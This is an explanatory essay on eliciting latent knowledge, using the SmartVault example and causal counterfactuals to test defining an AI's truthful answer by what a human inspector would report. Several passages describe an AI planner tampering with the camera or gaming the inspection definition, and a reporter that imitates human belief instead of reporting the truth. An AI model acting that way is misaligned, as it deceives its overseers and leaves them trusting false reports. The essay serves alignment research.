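# Defining an AI's truthful answer by what a human would report on inspecting

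## The vault example and the causal tools it needs

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot see. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a long report on the problem in December 2021. Most discussion of ELK concerns how to train a system that answers truthfully. But someone also has to define the truthful answer, which is hard when the system's internal picture of the world does not use human concepts. Under one candidate definition, the truthful answer to "is the diamond in the vault?" is whatever a human would report if they went and looked. Making this definition precise requires an example, which ARC's report supplies, and some tools from the theory of causation.

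### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them while the owner watches through a camera. The core of the system is a predictor, a trained model that uses the camera's observations so far to forecast what the camera will show if the vault carries out a candidate sequence of actions. People judge some of the forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A planner then searches many action sequences and picks the ones whose forecasts look best.

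This works without anyone understanding the actions, which is both its attraction and its weakness. The search selects for videos that look good, and keeping the diamond safe is only one way to get such a video. A plan might instead swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The forecast would then be accurate, because the camera will show a diamond, but the owner would wrongly conclude from it that the diamond is safe.

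More cameras would help for a while, but the paper argues that a sufficiently elaborate plan could defeat those too, and that it is needlessly dangerous for owners to keep adding sensors to protect themselves from their own AI. It proposes asking the system instead. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond after a robber has tampered with it, the computation behind the forecast must somehow take the tampering into account. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. The paper keeps "knows" in quotation marks because it gives only informal criteria for recognising clear cases of knowledge, not a formal definition.

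They also consider only what they call narrow questions, whose answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. "Is the diamond in the room?" is narrow when a thief has taken the diamond and left a replica. They do not ask a solution to settle whether an object that an AI built from scratch counts as a strawberry, because that question is not narrow.

### Two reporters that agree wherever humans can check

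The reporter is the part of the system that answers questions. In the baseline proposal of Christiano and colleagues, it is a second output attached to the predictor. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on, but produces an answer in words instead of a video. To train it, the developers collect scenes that humans can follow completely, such as those in which a weak AI runs the actuators and any tampering is clumsy and obvious. They reward correct answers in these scenes and hope that the reporter also answers correctly in scenes nobody can follow.

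To test that hope in theory, the paper uses a simple model of how the predictor and the human each reason. Both use a Bayes net, which is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, computes probabilities for everything else, and reads off the second part of the video. The human sees the whole video and the actions, infers probabilities for the variables in her own net, and answers from those that bear on the question. The paper acknowledges that any real trained model will be messier, but argues that a method meant to work in every case must also work in this simple one.

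Training might produce a direct translator or a human simulator. A direct translator converts the predictor's finished picture of the situation into values for the human's variables and answers from those. If the predictor's net has the diamond in a robber's bag, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, whatever the camera shows. A human simulator carries over only the video and the actions, runs the human's own inference on them, and answers with what a human would believe after watching.

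The two reporters give the same answers on the training scenes, because the developers chose scenes that lead a person watching them to believe the truth. Both reporters therefore get the same training loss, the error score that training reduces. If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower loss than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes. The reporters' answers differ only where the video would fool a human, which is where the owner needs the answer.

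Harder training scenes do not obviously fix this. Suppose a trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool a second human who is watching, and then labels the scene herself. Say the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the scene wrong, which is progress. But a reporter that reasons like a human, only more thoroughly, checks all hundred flaws and gets the scene right. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physical principles that no human understands.

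Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove theorems about this worry. They use one model for the AI's environment and another for the AI's beliefs about it. An answer about a variable Y is truthful if it gives Y's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable in the AI's own model, given what the AI observes. They prove that if the evaluators never err during training but would err in some situation outside it, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce an "evaluation simulator", their generalisation of the human simulator. If the evaluators do err during training, and in a way the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The first result shows only that training can produce an evaluation simulator; how often it does in practice is an empirical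 question. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) bases a practical proposal on the distinction. It proposes training language models under oversight of varying quality, in the hope of using what they have learned about an ideal evaluator.

### When the two models use different variables

Christiano and colleagues give an example of what a direct translator would have to do. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, and the value of each is whatever occupies that point. The translation is easy to write down in this case. The translator searches the points for the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers its coordinates, and sets the human's variable to that option.

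This is a mild case of ontology mismatch, in which the predictor's variables do not line up with human concepts. It is mild because they can still take the value "diamond". If they recorded only atoms or fields, the translator would need a rule for which arrangements of these amount to a diamond before it could look for one. The authors use such gaps between levels of physics as simplified illustrations and do not think them very likely. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the predictor's internal quantities are neither finer nor coarser versions of human concepts and a person might not recognise them as concepts at all.

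When ARC announced the report, it identified the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a post inviting solutions, assumes that a mapping exists because both models reflect the same underlying reality. But it also says that nobody at ARC knew how to do the translation, and that a search for any mapping at all may return the human simulator. A related post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, gives one reason. The AI's model may lack a concept like "tree", and the simplest way to translate may be to have that model generate a video and then work out which state of the human's model could have produced it, which gives a misleading translation when the video is misleading.

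The theorems do not cover ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues assume that the true model and the AI's model contain the same variables, and they acknowledge that this excludes the problem. Their definition of honesty requires Y to appear in the AI's model. They leave for later work the question of what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in that model.

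The inspection definition is attractive because it seems to avoid the need for a variable in the predictor that corresponds to "diamond", which may not exist. Cameras and microphones can record a person walking into the room and saying "yes, it's here", and developers train the predictor to forecast recordings. But on most days nobody walks in, so the definition depends on what a person would say if they did.

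### Causal models, and setting a variable as against seeing it

A causal model consists of variables, a graph and a rule for each variable. Suppose a neighbour sometimes carries an umbrella. Let W be 1 if it rains in the morning and 0 if not, and let U be 1 if she leaves home with an umbrella and 0 if not. The graph has one arrow, from W to U, because the weather affects what she carries but not the other way round. The rule for W is that it rains with probability 0.3. The rule for U is that she takes the umbrella with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.2 if it is dry.

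An arrow marks a direct cause, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, whether a cause is direct depends on the variables chosen. If we add a variable for whether she looked out of the window, the single arrow may become a chain. We also assume that anything left out of the model has values that keep its rules correct. The entry gives the example of a gas grill, whose equations leave out oxygen on the assumption that there is enough of it.

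Suppose you see the neighbour with her umbrella. The probability that it rains and she carries it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that it is dry and she carries it is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The probability of rain given the umbrella, written P(W=1 | U=1), is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, more than double the 0.3 it was before you saw her. This calculation is called conditioning.

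If you hand her an umbrella as she leaves, whatever the weather, that is an intervention, written do(U=1). To compute its effect, you replace the rule that normally sets U with "U=1" and leave every other rule unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow into U. You can no longer infer anything about the weather from the umbrella, so P(W=1 | do(U=1)) is 0.3, the same as before the intervention.

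The gap can be just as wide when neither variable causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that causes her both to eat bananas and to suffer migraines. In this example, her probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she has eaten a banana and 0.26 given do(she eats a banana). If she relied on the first figure, she would avoid bananas even though they don't cause her migraines.

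Let I be 1 if a human inspects the vault by going in and looking. Guards may well go in mostly when something seems wrong. Conditioning on I=1 would then select mostly those days, and what the guards find on them is a poor guide to what is in the vault on an ordinary day. The definition therefore uses do(I=1), which represents sending someone in whether or not anything seems wrong, so that the causes of the inspection don't affect the answer.

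Observed frequencies alone do not determine what an intervention would do. The neighbour's figures fit equally well a model with the arrow reversed, in which her carrying an umbrella affects whether it rains. In that model, she carries an umbrella with probability 0.41, and it rains with probability about 0.66 if she does and 0.05 if she does not. Both models give the same probabilities when people only observe, but in the reversed model, handing her an umbrella raises the chance of rain to about 0.66. People reject that model only because they already know which way the causation runs.

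### Counterfactuals in three steps

"What would a human have reported?" is also a question about a particular occasion, such as one when the camera showed a diamond and nobody went in. Such questions are counterfactuals, and Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a three-step procedure for answering them. The first step revises the probabilities of the background conditions in light of what happened. The second sets the variable by replacing its rule, as in any intervention. The third recomputes the outcome with the revised probabilities and altered rules. Pearl describes these steps metaphorically as explaining the past, bending the course of history as little as possible, and predicting the future.

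So far the neighbour's rule uses a bare probability ("with probability 0.9"), which gives the first step nothing to revise. We now let chance assign her one of four habits each morning, independently of the weather. The habits are to carry the umbrella always, only in rain, never, or only when it is dry (as a parasol). Each row below gives one habit, and columns A and B give two probability distributions over them.

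| Habit | Carries it in rain | Carries it when dry | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | yes | yes | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Only in rain | yes | no | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Never | no | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| Only when dry | no | yes | 0 | 0.1 |

In column A, this morning was dry and she went out without an umbrella. Had it rained, would she have carried one? The evidence rules out "always", leaving "only in rain" at 0.7 and "never" at 0.1, which rescale to 0.875 and 0.125. Setting W=1 then gives a probability of 0.875 that she carries the umbrella. Without the evidence, do(W=1) gives 0.9. The first figure is slightly lower because a morning without an umbrella is some evidence that she never takes one.

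In column B the same evidence is consistent with only one habit, so the answer is 1. Yet both columns yield the original rules, 0.9 in rain and 0.2 when dry, so no record of her mornings and no experiment with the weather could tell them apart. A graph with probabilities therefore determines the effects of interventions but in general only bounds the probability of a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Under its assumed figures, the probability that he would have escaped the cancer without the exposure could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1. Narrowing this range requires the full rules, including how the unobserved chance factors work.

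The order of the steps matters too. If doctors give a patient a drug and then observe that she did not recover, the probability that she recovered is trivially zero. But if we know only that a patient did not recover, whether she would have recovered with the drug has no trivial answer, because the observation comes from the actual world and the treatment belongs to a hypothetical one. A vault that nobody entered is like the second patient, because the video was recorded without an inspection and we want to know what a human would have reported if they had inspected the vault.

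These causal tools presuppose a model, and ELK involves at least two. The human has a coarse one, with variables for diamonds, cameras and people looking. The predictor may have a causal model of its own, in whatever variables training produced, but it may not. The Bayes nets in the ELK report forecast by conditioning alone, which doesn't require the arrows to point from causes to effects. "A human inspects" is also a human concept, like "diamond", so someone who wants to set it to 1 inside the predictor must first find it there. One might instead pair the two models so that interventions in one match interventions in the other, which is the idea behind causal abstraction. Can "what a human would report on inspecting" fix the meaning of "is the diamond there?", and in whose model does one compute that report?

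## The definition applied to a vault that nobody inspects

On most days the alarm stays quiet, the camera shows the diamond and nobody enters the vault. Nobody reports on the diamond either, so an answer to "is the diamond there?" has no report to agree or disagree with. The inspection definition uses the report that an inspector would have made. If e is the evidence about the day, the answer is

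P(R=1 under do(I=1), given e).

This is the probability that someone sent into the vault would have reported that the diamond was there, given everything observed that day.

The do-operation matters because R is 1 only if an inspector reports the diamond present. On a day without an inspection, R is 0 and so is the ordinary conditional probability P(R=1 | e), even if the diamond is in the vault.

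The formula yields a probability because the evidence usually leaves some doubt about what the inspector would have said, even though on any given day there is a fact about what the inspector would have said. Friedl and colleagues' distinction between truth and honesty also applies here. An answer is truthful if it gives the report the inspector would have made, and honest if it gives the report that is most probable under the AI's own model.

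### Waiting for the alarm, or sending someone in

This example and its numbers are invented. Thieves take the diamond on 10% of days. The alarm rings in 90% of thefts and on 5% of other days, and the guards go in whenever it rings and at no other time. The thieves also make the camera keep showing a diamond in half of the thefts where the alarm rings and half of those where it doesn't. On days without a theft, the camera shows the real diamond. Inspectors report accurately, and we assume for now that nothing else in the vault reacts to an inspection.

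In the graph, D (diamond present) has arrows to A (alarm) and C (camera shows diamond). A has an arrow to I (inspection), because the alarm brings the guards. D and I both have arrows to R (report), because the report depends on what was there and whether anyone looked. Over 1,000 days, we should expect the following:

| Diamond | Alarm | Camera shows diamond | Guards go in | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
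| there | quiet | yes | no | 855 |
| there | rings | yes | yes | 45 |
| gone | rings | yes | yes | 45 |
| gone | rings | no | yes | 45 |
| gone | quiet | yes | no | 5 |
| gone | quiet | no | no | 5 |

The guards go in on 135 of these days and find the diamond on 45 of them, so conditioning on an inspection gives P(R=1 | I=1) = 45/135, or 1/3. This is the right probability for someone who has just seen the guards run in. An owner who applied it to any given day would be badly misled, because the diamond is there nine days in ten.

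To compute the effect of do(I=1), we replace the guards' rule ("go in if the alarm rings") with "go in". Someone now enters on all 1,000 days. The thieves, the alarm and the camera behave as before, and the inspector reports the diamond on 900 days, so P(R=1 | do(I=1)) is 0.90.

### A quiet day with the diamond on camera

On an ordinary day, the evidence e is that the camera shows the diamond, the alarm is quiet and nobody goes in. To apply Pearl's three steps, we first keep only the days that fit e, which are the 855 quiet days with the diamond in place and the 5 on which thieves took it and fooled the camera. We then imagine sending an inspector in on each of those 860 days. The inspector would report the diamond on 855 of them, so the probability of that report is 855/860, or about 0.994.

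Adding I=1 to the evidence e and conditioning on both gives an undefined probability, because e already contains I=0. No day in the table has guards both going in and staying out, so the calculation would divide zero days by zero days.

Dropping I=0 from the evidence doesn't help, because the guards never go in on a quiet day. If we also drop the fact that the alarm was quiet, we can use the 90 days when the camera shows the diamond and the guards go in. They find the diamond on 45 of those days, which gives a probability of 1/2. But the alarm rang on all 90 days, and we are asking about a day when it was quiet.

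A less strict rule for the guards would still leave a problem. Suppose they also act on tip-offs. A tip-off brings them in on 4 of the 5 quiet days when thieves fooled the camera, and on 1 of the 855 quiet days when nothing was wrong. We can now condition on an inspection, a quiet alarm and a diamond on camera without dividing by zero. Five days fit, and the guards find the diamond on one of them, so the answer is 0.2. That is correct for days with a tip-off, but there was no tip-off on the day in question.

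A trained model could go wrong in much the same way. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses a plan to install randomly chosen kinds of sensors in randomly chosen places and train a model to predict each sensor's reading from its description. The developers would then give the model descriptions of sensors they had never installed and show a human the predicted readings. But every description in training came with a real sensor. If the model can tell which sensors exist, it may treat a description of a missing one as a clue about the person who typed it, and conclude that something odd is going on. The post argues that this may well be the most natural behaviour for a predictor that understands the world well, because the intended answer requires reasoning about a situation that the predictor knows to be false, and none of its other tasks required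 that. Conditioning on the sensor's existence against strong evidence would not be safe either, since the model's predictions could become very strange. The post claims only that these failures are possible. It adds that "would have shown" may itself be unclear if the AI would have tampered with the extra sensor too.

The same risk arises if the owner asks the predictor what an inspector reported today, but nobody inspected the vault. The predictor might forecast a typical report from days when an inspector does go in, or it might infer that the records are faulty. Neither answers the question the owner meant.

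The wording of the formula also matters, because the more common expression P(R=1 | do(I=1), e) describes evidence gathered in the world where the inspection takes place, and nobody could observe I=0 there. Leaving out I=0 and keeping the rest of the evidence gives 0.994 again in the original example, because the guards' absence adds no information once we know that the alarm was quiet.

With tip-offs, the guards' absence is evidence that the diamond is there. Of the 860 quiet days with a diamond on camera, the guards stay out on 855, and the diamond is there on 854 of those and gone on 1. The counterfactual answer is then 854/855, or 0.999. Leaving out I=0 would give 0.994, which puts the chance of a theft at about 0.6% instead of 0.1%. The formula therefore keeps "given e", with I=0 included, outside the do-operation.

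### Why a hypothetical report might help

So far e contains only things the owner can observe. If she knew the frequencies in the table, she would also get 0.994, and so would a human simulator that imitated her. The definition becomes useful when the predictor has evidence that she can't interpret.

Suppose the predictor uses a log of the vault's motors that the owner cannot read. One sequence of movements appears in the log on all 5 of the days when thieves get past both the alarm and the camera, and on 1 of the 855 quiet days with no theft. If today's log contains that sequence, six days fit the evidence, and an inspector would report the diamond on one of them. The answer under the definition falls to 1/6, or about 0.17, while the human simulator still answers 0.994. The two answers differ because the human simulator predicts what a person would say after watching the video, whereas the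 definition requires predicting what a person would say after going into the vault.

The definition is appealing partly because sensors can record a report. On any day when someone inspects the vault, the developers can compare the forecast with the recording. They have no comparable check on a claim that some pattern among the predictor's variables represents the diamond, and people could argue about such a claim without agreeing on what would settle it.

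The definition also leaves it to the inspector to decide what counts as a diamond. Even if the predictor represents the vault as atoms or fields, nobody has to specify which arrangements of them are diamonds. Light from the stand reaches the inspector's eyes, her brain processes it, and she reports what she sees. If the predictor can forecast all of this using its own representation, the simulated inspector applies the human concept of a diamond within the forecast.

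Christiano and colleagues already expect a strong predictor to know a lot about human speech. They think a model understands a question if it can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question meant to clarify its terms. For example, people will say no if asked whether the diamond is still in the vault after a thief has swapped it for glass. A model that can predict such answers has a fair grasp of what the owner means.

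That ability covers only part of what the definition needs. Someone answering a question about a hypothetical thief is given the facts in the question, but an inspector has to find them in the vault. The predictor must therefore forecast both what she would find and how she would describe it. A model could be excellent at predicting her description of given facts but poor at predicting what she would have found in an inspection that never happened.

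Because the definition makes the answer observable, it relies on the inspector's report being good evidence about the diamond, which was an assumption in the constructed example. Christiano and colleagues count a human who visits the vault and writes a report as one more sensor, and a sensor can be wrong or tampered with.

The example also leaves out the hardest part, which is getting the answer from a predictor that has no variable for the diamond. Every figure above came from counting days on which the diamond was there. That works because the table has a column for D, and because the formula always equals P(D=1 | e) when inspectors are accurate and the inspection changes nothing else. A predictor with no such variable would have to work out the inspector's report some other way, and its graph and the human's might give different answers. The hope is that another way exists and that developers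 can ask the predictor to use it without first finding the diamond among its variables.

### Where the idea comes from

The formula is a reconstruction. Several works on AI oversight come close to it, but none of those discussed here defines the truthful answer this way.

The nearest proposal is *human in the counterfactual loop*, a post about supervising autonomous systems such as those that trade assets or operate heavy machinery. Because human attention is slow and expensive, the post proposes consulting a person very rarely. Whenever the system needs feedback, it flips a coin that lands heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. If it lands heads, the system gives a human the relevant context and asks for a judgment, which may arrive long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what feedback the human would give if the coin landed heads, and decides as though it had received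 that feedback.

The coin removes most of the difficulty with conditioning. As long as the predictor cannot predict how the coin will land, the question "what would the human say if consulted?" becomes "given that the coin lands heads, what will the human say?" Any useful predictor must be able to answer conditional questions like the second.

The same method works in the vault. Suppose a coin lands heads on one day in a hundred, and an inspector goes in on those days, whatever the alarm is doing. Over 100,000 days, we expect 1,000 heads, and we expect the inspector to find the diamond on 900 of those days. On 860 of the 1,000 days, the alarm is quiet and the camera shows a diamond, and the inspector finds it on 855 of them. Conditioning on heads therefore gives a 0.90 probability that the inspector finds the diamond without further evidence, and 0.994 when the alarm is quiet and the camera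 shows a diamond, the same values the do-operation gave.

However, one has to condition on the coin, not just on someone having gone in. If the guards also keep answering the alarm, most inspections still happen because of the alarm, and only about 37% of all inspections find the diamond.

The post argues that the probability of heads should stay above zero because the humans need some practice to remember their task, and the system needs examples of their judgments to learn from. It also considers a predictor that can handle more extreme counterfactuals. Developers could ask such a system what Bob would say if they had trained him to oversee it, even if no Bob ever oversees it. This is very close to asking about a vault that nobody inspects. But the post conservatively assumes that good predictions require a real chance that the humans will be consulted.

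Its purpose also differs from that of the inspection definition. The feedback in the post records whether a human approves of a decision, and a human who has seen misleading information can approve of a bad one. An inspector instead reports on the state of the vault. To turn the post's proposal into the inspection definition, we have to change both what the human does when consulted (go and look, instead of judging the plan) and what the answer is for.

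The scheme is also known as "counterfactual oversight". *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* attributes a post on it to Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report on ELK, and describes the scheme as a "counterfactual oracle" applied to imitating humans. As the title indicates, a counterfactual oracle in machine learning is a system that keeps learning as it runs, from episodes that its developers pick at random.

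Christiano and colleagues say little about counterfactuals in the 2021 report. They list specifying them, along with defining honesty, among the problems they are not working on. They expect some of these problems to come up in any serious attempt at ELK, but think that solving them, or even saying what a solution should look like, is much harder before a concrete situation calls for one.

Their informal criteria still use a counterfactual. Suppose robbers take the diamond and put up a screen with a picture of it, and the screen later rips. A predictor that forecasts the rip gets a low loss because the diamond is gone. If the diamond had stayed, the same forecast would have been badly wrong. One criterion is a contrast between the loss that the model's output gets in the real world and the loss it would get in "some kind of counterfactual" where the other answer is better. If the same feature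 of the computation explains this contrast and tracks the diamond, that counts towards saying that the predictor knows about the theft. This test compares the forecast's error with and without the diamond, whereas the inspection definition keeps the diamond fixed and varies whether anyone looks.

Counterfactuals come up again in an appendix on how a solution to ELK could guide a powerful AI. The appendix sketches an approach known as indirect normativity, in which the AI acts on judgments that people would reach after they had time to learn and reflect. The AI would have to answer questions such as how a person would reply next week if the AI took one action today and another later on. Of all the questions in the report, this is perhaps the most like "what would an inspector have said?" The report leaves open whether it is reasonable to ask an AI such things, and calls it plausible only because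 any agent that plans far ahead has to consider similar questions, at least implicitly.

The scheme must also handle manipulation that its victims never notice. In one example, a marketer who wants more paperclips in the world shows someone a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person decides to devote his time to making them. Nothing in his history looks wrong to him. But if he had watched any of the other advertisements he might just as easily have seen, he would almost certainly have thought the paperclip plan was a bad one. The hope is to detect such cases by comparing the many ways the future could have gone.

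In an aside on counterfactuals, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" notes that this comparison is relatively easy when the AI itself chooses among actions and predicts the consequences of each. It is much harder when the AI reasons about other agents, such as adversaries or future copies of itself, who are weighing several options. The paper says it is fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even after someone has solved the narrow version of ELK. It can leave the problem until then because its problem statement relies on informal judgments about what a model knows. Someone who adopts the inspection definition has to deal with at least one counterfactual before solving narrow ELK, because otherwise there is no right answer for the reporter to give on a day when nobody enters the vault.

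## Inspections that change the thing inspected or fail to see it

The answer of 0.994 for a quiet day relied on the assumptions that inspectors report accurately and that nothing else in the vault reacts to an inspection. Without them, the definition can give a wrong answer even if the causal model behind it is completely correct.

### A thief who puts the diamond back

Suppose thieves have taken the diamond and are keeping it nearby while a lookout watches the guardroom. If a guard sets out for the vault, the lookout signals an accomplice, who tries to put the diamond back before the guard arrives and succeeds with probability 0.8. Today no guard set out, and the diamond is in the thieves' bag.

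The correct answer to "is the diamond in the vault?" is no. But under do(I=1) a guard sets out, the accomplice gets the diamond back in time with probability 0.8, and the guard accurately reports what she finds. Under the definition, the answer is therefore "present" with probability 0.8. The causal model contains no mistake. It has an arrow from I to D because inspections affect where the diamond is, and the do-operation leaves that arrow in place because it removes only the arrows into I.

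A thief who returns the diamond when a guard sets out to inspect can remove the definition's advantage over a human simulator. On six days that looked safe to the owner, the motor log, which only the predictor could read, showed a telltale sequence, and the diamond was gone on five of them. For those days, the definition gave a probability of 1/6 that the diamond was there, while a human simulator gave 0.994. Now suppose that on each of the five days the thieves would have returned the diamond with probability 0.8 if a guard had set out. Inspectors would then find it on an average of 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 of the six days, so the definition's answer rises to 5/6, although the diamond is still missing on five of the six days when nobody inspects.

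The opposite error is also possible. If the vault drops the diamond through a trapdoor whenever someone approaches, an inspector would report it missing, so under the definition the truthful answer is "absent" even while the diamond is on its stand.

Arrangements like these would rarely arise by chance, but the SmartVault's planner searches many plans for the ones that score best. If the owner scored plans by the inspection definition, a plan that gave the diamond away but reliably brought it back whenever a guard set out to inspect the vault would score as well as one that kept it safe. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of an agent's environment manipulable if deliberate actions can easily cause harm there, and stable if the side effects of other actions are unlikely to cause harm there. It compares something that is both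 to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. A vault could also be both, undisturbed by years of guards walking in and out but easy for a planner to rig.

### "Has nobody entered since noon?"

At three o'clock the owner asks whether the vault has had no visitors since noon. Let N be 1 if nobody has entered and 0 otherwise, and suppose N is 1 on 95 afternoons out of 100. Inspecting the vault requires going in, so under do(I=1), N is 0 every afternoon, and an honest inspector would have to report that someone has entered, because she has. Under the definition, the answer is therefore "no" with probability 1, whatever the evidence. That answer is wrong on 95 afternoons out of 100 and right on the other 5 only by luck.

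The owner could tell the inspector not to count herself, which works here because her own entry is easy to discount. Her effect is less easy to discount if the question is whether the vault is dark, when she needs a torch to see, or whether the air inside is still dry, when she has just opened the door. Each question needs its own instruction, and whoever writes it must already know how an inspection affects the thing being inspected.

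Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, traced it through the work of several well-known epistemologists, including Roderick Chisholm and Gilbert Harman, and also found it in ethics, for example in John Rawls's definition of "good". Roughly as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes it, the mistake is to analyse a statement by what would happen under some condition while ignoring that the statement's truth may depend on whether the condition holds. Here the statement is "nobody has entered" and the condition is that a human inspects.

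The inspection definition closely resembles antirealist definitions of truth, which typically appeal to what a rational enquirer would believe if she were suitably informed. *Antirealism and the Conditional Fallacy* examines the charge that such a definition has absurd consequences, such as that a rational enquirer necessarily exists. One can reconstruct the argument with the statement "there are no rational enquirers". If there were a suitably informed enquirer, she would know that she existed and would not believe the statement. The definition therefore makes the statement false, even in a universe without minds. Applied to the vault, the same reasoning would appear to prove that someone enters it every afternoon.

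### Dispositions that vanish when tested

Philosophers have discussed the fallacy most thoroughly in work on dispositions, such as fragility and solubility. On what they call the simple conditional analysis, an object is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if it underwent the stimulus. *The conditional fallacy* (Dever, Bonevac and Sosa, 2006) uses the example of a lump of sugar, which on this analysis is soluble if and only if it would dissolve if submerged. The inspection definition has the same form, with a human inspection as the stimulus and a report of a diamond as the response.

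C. B. Martin published the standard counterexample in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would conduct if touched, so it counts as live under the simple analysis, even though it is dead. The accomplice plays the same role in the vault example. Martin's device can also run in reverse and make a live wire dead at the moment of contact, which corresponds to the trapdoor.

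In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis considered the simple analysis decisively refuted and defended the refutation against several objections. One objection is that an object with a finkish disposition, one that would vanish if put to the test, really has a compound disposition. Such a glass would be disposed to break if struck but also to lose that disposition if struck, and it would be misleading to consider the first apart from the second. Lewis replied that the loss need not come from any disposition of the glass. He imagined a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and leaves it unaltered, but who will cast a spell if anyone strikes it, making it unbreakable before it can shatter. The glass would not break if struck. Yet it is an exact duplicate of other glasses that plainly are fragile, and Lewis held that duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so it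 is fragile too.

Some philosophers, such as Choi, still defend the simple conditional analysis. They say that a glass in protective packing is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that Choi's defence and a similar one both fail. In *Minkish dispositions*, Hájek also disputes that finkish dispositions refute the analysis, though he offers other counterexamples to it. But according to *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, the standard and widely shared view is that the conditional analysis is false.

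This defence is weaker for the vault than for the wire or the glass. Whether a wire with an electro-fink counts as live depends partly on how we choose to use the word "live", but no such choice affects whether a diamond in a thief's bag is in the vault. ELK is about clear-cut questions like this. The owner asked whether the diamond is in the vault, so someone who insists that it "is present" in the sense that an inspector would find it is answering a different question.

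### Inspectors who miss a fake

So far the inspectors have reported accurately on whatever they found. Suppose instead that thieves have taken the diamond and left a fake on the stand. The fake passes a glance with probability 0.7 and a laboratory test with probability 0.05, while a real diamond always passes both. If nothing reacts to the inspection, the definition wrongly gives the answer "present" with probability 0.7 when "inspects" means a glance and 0.05 when it means a laboratory test.

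We could therefore define inspection as the most thorough test available, but such a test takes equipment, staff and time, which gives the thieves more chances to notice it. Let r be the probability that they return the real diamond before the test, and f the probability that the fake passes if they don't. Under this definition, the truthful answer is "present" with probability r + (1 − r)f.

| Inspection | Diamond returned first (r) | Fake passes (f) | Definition says "present" |
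|---|---|---|---|
| Glance, no warning | 0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Laboratory test, no warning | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Laboratory test, thieves notice | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

In the last row, the more accurate test gives the worse answer. The laboratory test does better than an unannounced glance only if r is below about 0.68. Carrying the stone to the laboratory also removes it from the vault, so a technician answering strictly in the present tense would have to say it was not there.

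Philosophers of dispositions distinguish failures like the fake from the electro-fink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one of their examples, in which a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it doesn't seem disposed to break. The man is a mimicker, because he produces the response even though the dish lacks the disposition. A fake diamond is a mimicker too. Packing material around a fragile glass is a masker, because it leaves the glass fragile but blocks the process by which a blow would break it. A real diamond in a box that the inspector doesn't think to open would be masked in this way.

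Sometimes the inspection changes the inspector. Lewis recounts Saul Kripke's example of "killer yellow", a shade that instantly kills anyone who sees it. Lewis suggests that the colour keeps its disposition to look yellow to us as we now are, but that we lose our disposition to respond. Similarly, if the owner asks whether the air in the vault is poisonous, and it is, the inspector may die before reporting. Under a definition that counts only a report of "yes" as a yes, the truthful answer would then be that the air is safe.

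Lewis answered masks and mimickers by specifying the stimulus and the response more precisely. A poison is something that kills if you swallow it *without its antidote*, and a fragile thing is one that breaks by a certain direct and standard process. Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, assesses whether this and other strategies can protect Lewis's theory. In the vault, we could require that the report come about in the standard way, by the inspector seeing a diamond. That would rule out the fake, but only by putting the word "diamond" into the definition.

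### Inspecting after the fact

An inspection cannot change what was true before it began. If the owner asks where the diamond was at noon, and the guard sets out at 12:01, nothing the guard does can change the answer. Inspecting afterward also fully fixes the question about visitors. An inspector who goes in at 3:01 can read the counter on the door and report whether anyone entered between noon and three, because her own entry falls outside that period.

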